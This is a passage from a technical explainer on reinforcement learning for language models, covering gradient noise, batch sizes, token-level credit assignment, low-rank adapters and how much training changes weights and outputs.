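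The pass rate is also unknown, and GRPO estimates it from a small group of rollouts. For a pass rate of 25% and eight rollouts, the group's average has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the baseline is noisy too. Xu and Ding instead keep a running estimate for each prompt, which requires only one rollout per prompt at each step. Each update discounts older results, more heavily if the model has changed a lot since the prompt's last rollout. On five sets of hard maths problems, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored on average 3.4 points higher than one trained with GRPO.

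PPO reduces noise differently, with an extra network called the critic. The critic's errors can bias the gradient, making the average update point in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so PPO should do best with small batches and GRPO should catch up as batches grow. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons. In one, where language-model agents carried out tasks by typing commands on a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342).

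Generating more rollouts for the same prompt also reduces noise, but with a limit. For N prompts with G rollouts each, Huang and colleagues write the variance as

H/(NG) + (G − 1)C/(NG),

where H is the variance of a single rollout's update and C is the covariance between two rollouts for the same prompt. As G grows, the total approaches C/N, and only more prompts can reduce it further. This limit may be far away in practice. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, 128 prompts with eight rollouts each and 64 prompts with 16 each gave similar learning curves and similar gradient sizes.

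### Groups with no signal or only one success

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. For a pass rate p and G rollouts per group, the probability of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which depends strongly on p.

| Pass rate | Chance of no signal, 8 rollouts | Chance of no signal, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
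| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

The groups that do provide a signal can still be very noisy. At a pass rate of 1%, about 93% of the 16-rollout groups with any success have exactly one. Standard GRPO then gives the success an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each of the 15 failures about −0.26. The success accounts for 15/16 of the group's total squared advantage, so the update depends mostly on that one rollout, including its irrelevant tokens. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes the same problem and notes that GRPO's clipping doesn't remove this noise, because it can only reduce the weight of some terms.

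Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, work out how this noise depends on difficulty. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's update for a prompt is Gp(1 − p) times the difference between the average score vector of the successes and that of the failures. The variance of the difference is proportional to

1/(Gp) + 1/(G(1 − p)) = 1/(Gp(1 − p)).

Before the update multiplies it by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, a prompt's policy-gradient estimate has about 25 times as much variance at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%. The factor compensates by giving little weight to prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%. This weighting would be the best possible if every prompt had an equally strong signal.

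However, harder prompts may have a stronger signal. Decugis and colleagues tested weightings on programming problems and found that p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, worked well for a 32-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model did better when they multiplied that weight by another 1 − p, which favours harder problems. They suggest that smaller models have more to learn from harder problems. Of the weightings they tried, those that concentrated on problems with pass rates between 30% and 50% gave the best results.

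Developers can also avoid groups with no signal. Dynamic sampling discards them and generates more until the batch is full, but it still uses compute to generate the discarded rollouts. Xu and Ding instead use their running estimates to choose prompts in advance, giving more weight to those with pass rates near 50% and a small minimum weight to all others. These methods reduce noise in the update but also shift training away from the hardest problems, where a success would provide the most information.

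### A separate baseline for every token

Li, Xu and colleagues replace GRPO's single baseline with a different one for each position. At position t, it is the average reward of the group's rollouts, with each weighted by W_t, the sum of its squared score vectors up to that point:

baseline at t = (sum of reward × W_t) / (sum of W_t).

A rollout with many uncertain token choices so far has more weight in the baseline than a more predictable one. These weights change along the rollouts, and the baseline changes with them, so tokens in the same rollout receive different advantages. Calculating the exact score vectors would need a separate backward pass for every token, so the method instead uses the formula for the squared length at the logits, which needs only probabilities the model has already produced.

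With this baseline, groups of four rollouts matched the performance of groups of 32. The smaller groups used 66.03% fewer tokens when the model solved maths problems in a single answer, and 68.32% fewer when it could also run Python code over several turns. In a separate comparison with 16 rollouts per group, an eight-billion-parameter model reached a best score of 37.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. With Python, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 41.5%, compared with 27.6%. Part of the advantage came from stability, because the gradients in most of the competing runs suddenly grew very large and performance collapsed, often within about 100 steps, while the runs with the new baseline kept improving.

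The theory behind the method is less certain than these results. It assumes that the score vectors of different tokens in a rollout tend to point in similar directions, but the cross terms between the score vectors of sampled tokens average to zero. Correlations can appear once each vector is multiplied by its advantage, because all the tokens in a successful rollout receive a similar multiplier. The method did better than a variant that used only the squared length of the current token's score vector, which Li, Xu and colleagues take as evidence that such correlations matter. The baseline is optimal only under these approximations.

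### Measured noise and batch sizes

The critical batch size is a practical measure of gradient noise. Up to this size, a larger batch estimates the gradient better and allows proportionally fewer steps, so the model learns as much per sample as before. Beyond it, the model learns less per sample. A noisier gradient should therefore have a larger critical batch size.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size during the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. They continued training from each of several checkpoints for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The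 rise fits the calculation for text, in which the signal weakens as the model's predictions improve. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size as the critical size grew. This took 43% fewer steps and gave a slightly lower loss.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When they adjusted the learning rate for the batch size, batches of 512 to 8,192 responses gave nearly the same accuracy for the same total number of responses. With batches of 16,384, the model needed about 60% more responses to reach the target accuracy.

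The way a gradient's length changes with batch size shows how much of each update was noise. If a gradient were pure noise, its length would fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope between 512 and 8,192 responses was −0.468. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 reduced the gradient to 0.823 of its length, whereas pure noise would have fallen to 0.707.

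These figures allow only a rough estimate of the noise scale, because each batch size had its own training run and learning rate. If the squared length of the gradient is a fixed signal plus noise that halves each time the batch size doubles, a fall to 0.823 implies a noise scale of about 30,000 responses. The same value predicts a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the one measured. At 512 responses per update, the noise would be nearly 60 times as large as the squared signal.

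Critical batch sizes are safer to compare across the two stages than noise scales, because Merrill and colleagues found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by orders of magnitude in pretraining. The GRPO runs reached their critical batch size between 8,192 and 16,384 responses. If no response exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens that Li, Wang and colleagues used when selecting the problems, that is at most about 270 million tokens, or 16 times OLMo's critical batch size. This ratio is far smaller than the gap in bits per token, which is a factor of thousands or millions.

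The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and tests for wasted samples all differed. The GRPO runs also excluded problems the model always or never solved and favoured those with pass rates near 50%, which reduces noise. Even with the same critical batch size, two stages could differ greatly in how much the model learns from each update.

No known study measures gradient noise in pretraining and reinforcement learning on the same model. The closest, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each method on the harder levels of the MATH dataset and measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients. The ratio was much lower throughout training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, than with supervised fine-tuning. They attribute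 this partly to the single reward per rollout and partly to clipping and other adjustments in GRPO that reweight or suppress the gradients of some tokens.

The difference in noise affected which optimizer worked. Muon, which has performed well in pretraining, rescales each update so that all its main directions have about the same size. When the gradient is noisy, this enlarges directions that are mostly noise. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero with Muon but rose steadily with AdamW, a more common optimizer that doesn't equalize the directions.

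## Which tokens get the credit

Much of the noise in a policy-gradient update comes from tokens that receive an advantage even though they did not affect the result. Credit assignment means working out which tokens did.

### One slip in a long solution

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the squares of the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The roots are 2 and 3, so the answer is 4 + 9, or 13. The model writes a 200-token solution in five steps of 40 tokens each. In the third step it writes that 3² is 6, so its final answer is 10 and the reward is 0. The model solves this problem 70% of the time, so GRPO (without the division by the standard deviation) gives every token an advantage of −0.70.

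| Step | Chance of a correct final answer after the step | Advantage under GRPO | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | 75% | −0.70 | +0.05 |
| Finds the roots, 2 and 3 | 80% | −0.70 | +0.05 |
| Squares them, but writes 3² = 6 | 5% | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| Adds 4 and 6 to get 10 | 2% | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Gives 10 as the final answer | 0% | −0.70 | −0.02 |

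Each chance is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model continued many times from that point. It stays above zero after the slip because the model sometimes corrects its mistake. The changes in the last column divide the rollout's advantage of −0.70 among the steps, and nearly all of it falls on the slip. GRPO instead gives the correct factoring the same negative advantage as the slip.

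Over many rollouts, these errors average out, as in the earlier comparison of "factor" with "so". Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions begin with the correct factoring and 675 of those succeed, so their advantages sum to +45. The slip appears in 140 solutions, only 7 of which succeed, so their advantages sum to −91. Training therefore makes the correct factoring more likely and the slip less likely.

Comparing rollouts can't separate the effects of two steps that always occur together. Suppose the model writes 3² = 6 every time it squares the roots separately, and reaches 13 only with a different method, (2 + 3)² − 2 × 2 × 3. Squaring the roots separately and writing 3² = 6 then occur in the same rollouts and get the same rewards, however many rollouts are sampled. At the error, the model gives "6" a probability of almost 1, so the score vector is almost zero, and even a large advantage barely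 changes the logits there. The model therefore learns to avoid squaring the roots separately, which is a sound method, instead of learning that 3² is 9.

Penalizing a failed solution can also make a correct one less likely when the two share most of their tokens, because both depend on the same weights. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO's penalties on wrong answers sometimes lowered the probability of correct answers or left it almost unchanged. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that contributed most to this effect improved GRPO's maths results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives the same effect for agents that use tools, and shows that it grows when wrong actions resemble right ones.

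### A separate target at every position

Next-token prediction gives each position its own target, so there is no final score to divide among the tokens. If a textbook contains the same solution with 3² = 9, the target after the equals sign is "9". A model that gives "9" a probability of 5/6 and "6" a probability of 1/6 gets a push of +0.17 on "9" and −0.17 on "6", whatever happens in the other steps.

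Attention lets each position use values that the network computed at earlier ones, so backpropagating the error from "9" also adjusts how the network processed "the roots are 2 and 3". *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) measured how much this matters by training models with this backward flow between positions cut off. Small models such as GPT-2 showed little sign of preparing information at one position purely for later use, but larger models did so more. The policy gradient flows backwards through the same network, but each token's contribution is first multiplied by the advantage, which may be wrong for that token.

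Beirami's point that much of the surprise in a text is irrelevant to the task also applies to single tokens. An even choice between "so" and "hence" has a loss of 0.69, but the token "9", which determines whether the answer is right, has a loss of only 0.18.

Existing text also doesn't contain the model's own mistakes. The textbook always continues from "9", so the model gets no practice at continuing after it has written "6". Reinforcement learning provides that practice. Each of the 7 rollouts that recovered from the slip has an advantage of +0.30, so training on them makes the model more likely to correct such an error.

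Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Reinforcement Mid-Training* that most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. In their method, the model reasons before predicting a few selected tokens and earns a reward for each prediction that matches the text. It learns the other tokens by ordinary next-token prediction, because leaving them out would waste information about language. The method improved language-modelling performance by up to 64.91% over earlier methods, with 21% of the reasoning length. But it also limited the length of reasoning and moved gradually from easy to hard tokens, so it's unclear how much splitting the tokens this way contributed.

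### Predicting the chance of success

Many methods try to divide one outcome reward more accurately without a teacher or a grader for each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 56 core methods, though some of them use outside scores. The oldest approach is a value model, such as PPO's critic, which predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the tokens so far (second column of the table). In the simplest version that Lambert gives, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction (last column).

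Training an accurate value model has proved difficult. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked the value model of a seven-billion-parameter maths model against the results of 256 continuations from each intermediate step. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose during training, but only to 65%. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet it scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. A value model can probably do that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution.

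Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which causes further problems in long reasoning because the reward model has learned to score only finished answers. According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), such a critic gives lower values to earlier tokens because the answer is still incomplete. The advantages then depend on position in a way that favours short answers, and the model stops reasoning at length. The remedy is to train the critic on rollouts from a fixed model before reinforcement learning begins.

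*VAPO* (2025) adopts this remedy and also changes how the critic learns from distant rewards. In a common version of PPO, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% per token, so only 0.6% of that reward reaches the critic's training target 100 tokens earlier. *VAPO* avoids this decay by using separate settings for the critic and the model.

Value models can therefore work, as Wei and colleagues' small-batch comparisons also suggest, but they need a lot of memory. The critic for a seven-billion-parameter model took an extra 112 gigabytes in Kazemnejad and colleagues' setup.

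### Extra rollouts from intermediate points

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with direct measurement. Their method, VinePPO, restarts the model from the end of each step, samples nine continuations and averages their rewards. The change in this average from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the later step. These measurements also showed that, as in the worked solution, most steps hardly change the chance of success.

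With nine continuations per point, the measured drop at the slip has a standard error of about 0.15, so a true drop of 0.75 is easy to detect. The measured gain from finding the roots has a standard error of about 0.2, four times the true gain of 0.05. The method can therefore locate a serious mistake in a single rollout but needs many rollouts to detect small improvements.

On two sets of maths problems, VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO matched PPO's best result in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time, even though each step took up to five times as long. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it needed 2.8 times fewer steps and about two thirds of the time. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy.

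This accuracy requires a lot of sampling. Measuring the chance of success after each of the first four steps takes 36 continuations, which the model does not train on. They total about 3,600 tokens if each is as long as the rest of the original solution. The same checking program grades each continuation, so the method also gets more bits about the task from that program.

### Reasoning back from a success

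Restarting is easy for a maths solution, because the model only needs to read the earlier tokens again. It may be impossible for an agent that has already sent an email or changed a database. Hindsight methods instead look back at completed attempts. They ask whether an action is more common among successes than among all attempts that reached the same point:

P(action, given success) / P(action) = P(success, given action) / P(success).

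The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. In the worked example, one in six of the rollouts that find the right roots then makes the slip, but only about one in a hundred of those that succeed contains it. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives 1/16, which is also 5% divided by 80%. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 80% gives −0.75, the change in the table. Hindsight is therefore another way to estimate the same credit.

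Simple counting doesn't work for long agent tasks, because they rarely repeat the same action in the same words. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measured the probability the model then assigned to each action. They divided this probability by the average over the attempt's actions and added the resulting score to GRPO's advantage. With a seven-billion-parameter model, success on the household simulation ALFWorld rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when neighbouring steps shared credit. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 66.1% to 73.8%.

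These gains are large, but the score only roughly approximates the ratio. It divides by an average over different actions instead of by each action's own earlier probability, which favours any action with predictable wording. The method also multiplies the score by the reward, so if failure earns 0, every step of a failed attempt would get a hindsight value of 0, and the method couldn't pick out the slip in the worked solution. Qiu and Agarwal's finding that models often miss mistakes even with the solution in view is another reason for caution. *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies estimating the hindsight probability as the main practical difficulty and notes that Tan and colleagues' approach needs an extra pass through the model.

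*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wording problem by grouping actions with similar meanings. A text encoder converts each situation and action into a list of numbers. Two phrasings of the same search query get similar lists, so evidence about one also counts for the other. The method then scores actions by how typical they are of successful attempts. This reduced noise and stabilized training on long tasks. In the paper's comparison of the standard methods, GRPO became unstable as tasks grew longer, while PPO stayed stable but learned slowly because its critic needed time to train.

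A related approach rewards tokens that make the model more certain of its final answer. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for its answer just before and just after each token, and adds credit if its uncertainty falls. On a set of school maths problems, this shortened a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 47% without reducing its accuracy. But a token can make the model certain of a wrong answer. After "3² = 6", the model in the example is almost sure the answer is 10, so the method would penalize this error less than a filler word in the same failed solution.

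### Training only on uncertain tokens

Entropy takes much less computation to measure and can suggest where credit might belong. The entropy of a next-token distribution is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model is certain and larger when several tokens are plausible. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that an eight-billion-parameter model wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens, which they call "forking tokens", were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could branch.

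They then trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One version of each model learned from all tokens, and the other learned only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Model size | Average on six maths tests, all tokens | Average, top 20% only | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
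| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training the smallest model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that forking tokens produce nearly all the gains, possibly because training on them keeps the model exploring different lines of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on forking tokens also wrote answers about 24% longer, which may partly explain its higher score.

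*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A token can carry no more information about the outcome than its entropy, so a choice the model was certain to make can't explain why some rollouts succeed and others fail. At the slip, the entropy is 0.65 bits, and the choice between "9" and "6" gives 0.44 bits of information about success. In the paper's experiments, training only on the less uncertain tokens of successful solutions took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on the more uncertain ones.

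The limit works in only one direction, since an uncertain token may have no effect on the outcome. In the worked example, entropy is a poor guide to which token matters. The choice between "9" and "6" has an entropy of 0.45 in natural-log units, below Wang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.672, while an even choice between "so" and "hence" has an entropy of 0.69. A filter at that cutoff would discard the wrong digit and keep the filler word.

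### Challenges to the 20% result

The strongest challenge comes from training on randomly chosen tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a random 20% of its tokens. It scored 42.60, which is 97.8% of the 43.55 reached with full training. In a separate set of runs, training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave a score of 34.35, compared with 33.70 for a random 20% and 34.39 for all tokens. Training on the high-entropy tokens improved results on one standard maths test but reduced accuracy on AIME from 5.83% to 1.84%.

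A random fifth of the tokens gives the same average update as the full set, but with more noise. The result is therefore compatible with a few tokens providing most of the training signal, since a random sample includes a fifth of those too. But it shows that good performance with 20% of the tokens doesn't prove the other 80% were useless. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this only on the smaller model, for which Wang and colleagues had also found little difference, so the gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters still need an explanation.

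Other researchers question whether high entropy identifies the important tokens. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly function terms and formatting, such as "times" and line breaks. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appeared more often among the tokens with the lowest probabilities. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that many words occur in both high-entropy and low-entropy positions, and that the low-entropy positions include important reasoning steps.

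The cutoff matters in on-policy distillation too. In *TIP* (2026), one student model scored 78.6% on maths when trained on the most uncertain half of its tokens, compared with 76.7% when trained on all of them. Stricter cutoffs often did worse than using every token. Some of the lost signal was at positions where the student was confident but the teacher disagreed, as would happen with a confident arithmetic mistake.

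Evidence that doesn't rely on entropy also suggests that a small share of tokens matters most. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team generated solutions with a 32-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, but took the next token from the trained version wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the trained model's level of more than 25%. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices removed the whole gain. A model trained with DAPO had improved much more, and matching it required replacing about 8% of the tokens, including some where the original model had been confident.

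### What this does to token counts

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same token total can differ greatly in how many tokens contribute to learning. The better of Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs used the gradients of only a fifth of its sampled tokens. A run with VinePPO may generate many times more tokens than it trains on, and its total depends on whether the developer counts the extra continuations. When an agent uses a search engine, the results add tokens to the rollout, but developers usually exclude them from the update because the model didn't write them.

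The difference remains even if both developers count only the tokens their models trained on. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that the vast majority of sampled tokens are predictable, so they barely change the weights. If 5% of the tokens in one run and 20% in another are real choices, a billion tokens contain 50 million choices in the first run and 200 million in the second. Those counts would still include choices between interchangeable words such as "so" and "hence".

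## Whether bits received predict how much a model changes

Researchers have tested Schulman's prediction that a small set of trained parameters can hold everything a model learns in a run of reinforcement learning. Some limited how many parameters training could change. Others let training change every weight and measured how much the weights and the model's answers changed.

### Adapters of different ranks

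LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each fixed weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where r is the rank and α is a fixed scale. Full training of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns changes about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows, so training changes only 8,192 × r numbers.

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. For SFT, the team used Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions and answers, and part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters improved as quickly as full training throughout. Low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, and did so sooner at lower ranks, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity.

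The team used reinforcement learning to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They avoided Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining data is known to improve maths performance, which would make it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. A rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, the learning curves were almost identical for LoRAs of different ranks and for full training, and the models learned to backtrack and check their work with both methods.

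This fits Schulman's estimate of at most 320,000 bits for the MATH run, but it isn't a strict test of that estimate. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold 6 million bits. That would have been enough even if each rollout had carried ten bits, so a strict test needs a much smaller adapter.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues built one. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the strongest directions of each original weight matrix, which a singular value decomposition supplies as U, Σ and V, and recombines them through fixed random matrices P:

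W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many matrices can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trained number. The adapter can still change nearly every entry of the matrices it applies to, because each trained number scales a full matrix.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, going through the set three times with four rollouts per problem.

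| Trained parameters | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The 90,000 rollouts supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 52,000 if each problem has a single correct answer. The adapter could therefore keep at most 0.4% of the information the rewards might have carried.

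The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper's table of results on several tests lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the three-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. The baselines in that table come from another team's evaluation, so a different prompt or answer format might explain the higher baseline. If 88.2% is the right starting point, training 13 parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT made the model worse.

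Harder tests leave more room for improvement. After training on harder problems, the model with 13 trained parameters averaged 50.1% on six maths tests, compared with 40.3% before training and 55.2% after full training. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. These fractions are approximate because the scores before training and after full training also come from the other team.

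The result depends heavily on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case some of its gain could be recall. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which fits this explanation.

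The comparison with SFT changes two things at once, because the SFT runs had no reward and used solutions that the model hadn't written. Even if incidental details filled the adapter in SFT, as Morris and colleagues argue, a signal at every token doesn't always need a large adapter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a four-billion-parameter teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. It then trained a TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation, which scores every token, and rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, although its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible. On maths, distillation also gave the small adapter rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement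 learning did in the same number of steps. The storage an update needs seems to depend more on how simple the change is than on how many scores the model receives during training.

### Denser rewards and the rank they need

If storage were the limit, a reward with more information should require a higher LoRA rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO. The model received one grade per rollout, one score per reasoning step, or one score per token from a larger teacher. The 54 runs covered each reward type at five ranks from 1 to 256 and with full training, three times each.

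| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per rollout | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One score per step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One teacher score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Rank made no clear difference with any reward, though a test of 100 problems has a random error of about 5 percentage points. Scoring each step made training collapse at every rank, because the model could increase its reward by writing more steps and eventually stopped giving answers.

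Gernitis's conclusion that the experiment refutes the information argument goes too far, because even the smallest adapter may never have reached its capacity. Each run had 1,600 rollouts, so the single grades supplied at most 1,600 bits. By Gernitis's rough figures, a rank-1 adapter has at least 170,000 parameters, enough to store 340,000 bits. The teacher scored at most about 2.5 million tokens per run, and most such scores are close to zero, so the information in them might have fit too. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that more information produces more improvement. The teacher's scores were by far the most numerous, but they raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on average, while single grades raised it by 14.5, though longer training might have narrowed that gap.

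*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) also found little effect of rank when it combined an outcome reward with a teacher's scores. Average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for ranks from 8 to 128.

Other tests did find differences between ranks. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the AI developer kalomaze trained a four-billion-parameter model to sort names, and rank 1 was enough. When the same model had to put shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 learned clearly more slowly than ranks 16 and 64. The gaps were wider for a seven-billion-parameter model on long maths problems. The low ranks may only have needed more time or a different learning rate, because they were still improving when the sentence-ordering runs ended, and kalomaze used one scaling rule for all ranks instead of tuning each one.

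*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on hard DeepMath problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and only 4.7% at rank 128. The rank-128 adapter had 348 million trained parameters, so it can't have lacked capacity. The paper attributes the collapse to unstable optimization under the training procedure used for every rank. Adapter size therefore affects how training proceeds as well as how much the model can store. A difference in accuracy between ranks doesn't directly measure information, whichever rank does better.

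### How many weights change

Full training provides a different test because it can change every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. The reinforcement learning stage left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The reinforcement learning results include some methods that learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

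They then repeated two of the training runs from the start but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights had the same final values. This suggests that reinforcement learning works through a small part of the network. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a stricter treatment of rounding and found a similar difference, with 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

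Much of this pattern comes from how computers store numbers. Most developers keep weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can register a change only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% show no change after rounding to this format. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.000003 per step, while the smallest visible change is about 0.00004, so the weight must move in the same direction for around 13 steps before it shows any change. SFT typically uses higher learning rates, so more of its changes are visible.

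Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with 32-bit numbers instead and found no unchanged weights, though the models performed the same. The share of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence of how little a model learned, but it confirms that individual steps are small.

The number of weights that change doesn't measure the bits received either. In R1-Zero, 14% of the 671 billion parameters changed, or about 94 billion, while the rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits. So few bits can change so many weights because a single reward scales a gradient that covers the whole network. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had almost the highest possible rank. This doesn't have to contradict the success of rank-1 adapters, because many small movements that hardly affect performance can give a change a high rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the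 Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that most of the gain in reasoning lies in the single strongest direction of each matrix's change.

### How far the answers move

Comparing what the model writes before and after training measures change more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues did this to study forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less performance on unrelated tests.

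The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition network, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

Their theory accounts for why reinforcement learning tends to move a model less. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability α. The closest distribution that always succeeds keeps all the successful answers in their existing proportions and removes the rest. Each successful answer becomes 1/α times as likely, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

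log₂(1/α) bits,

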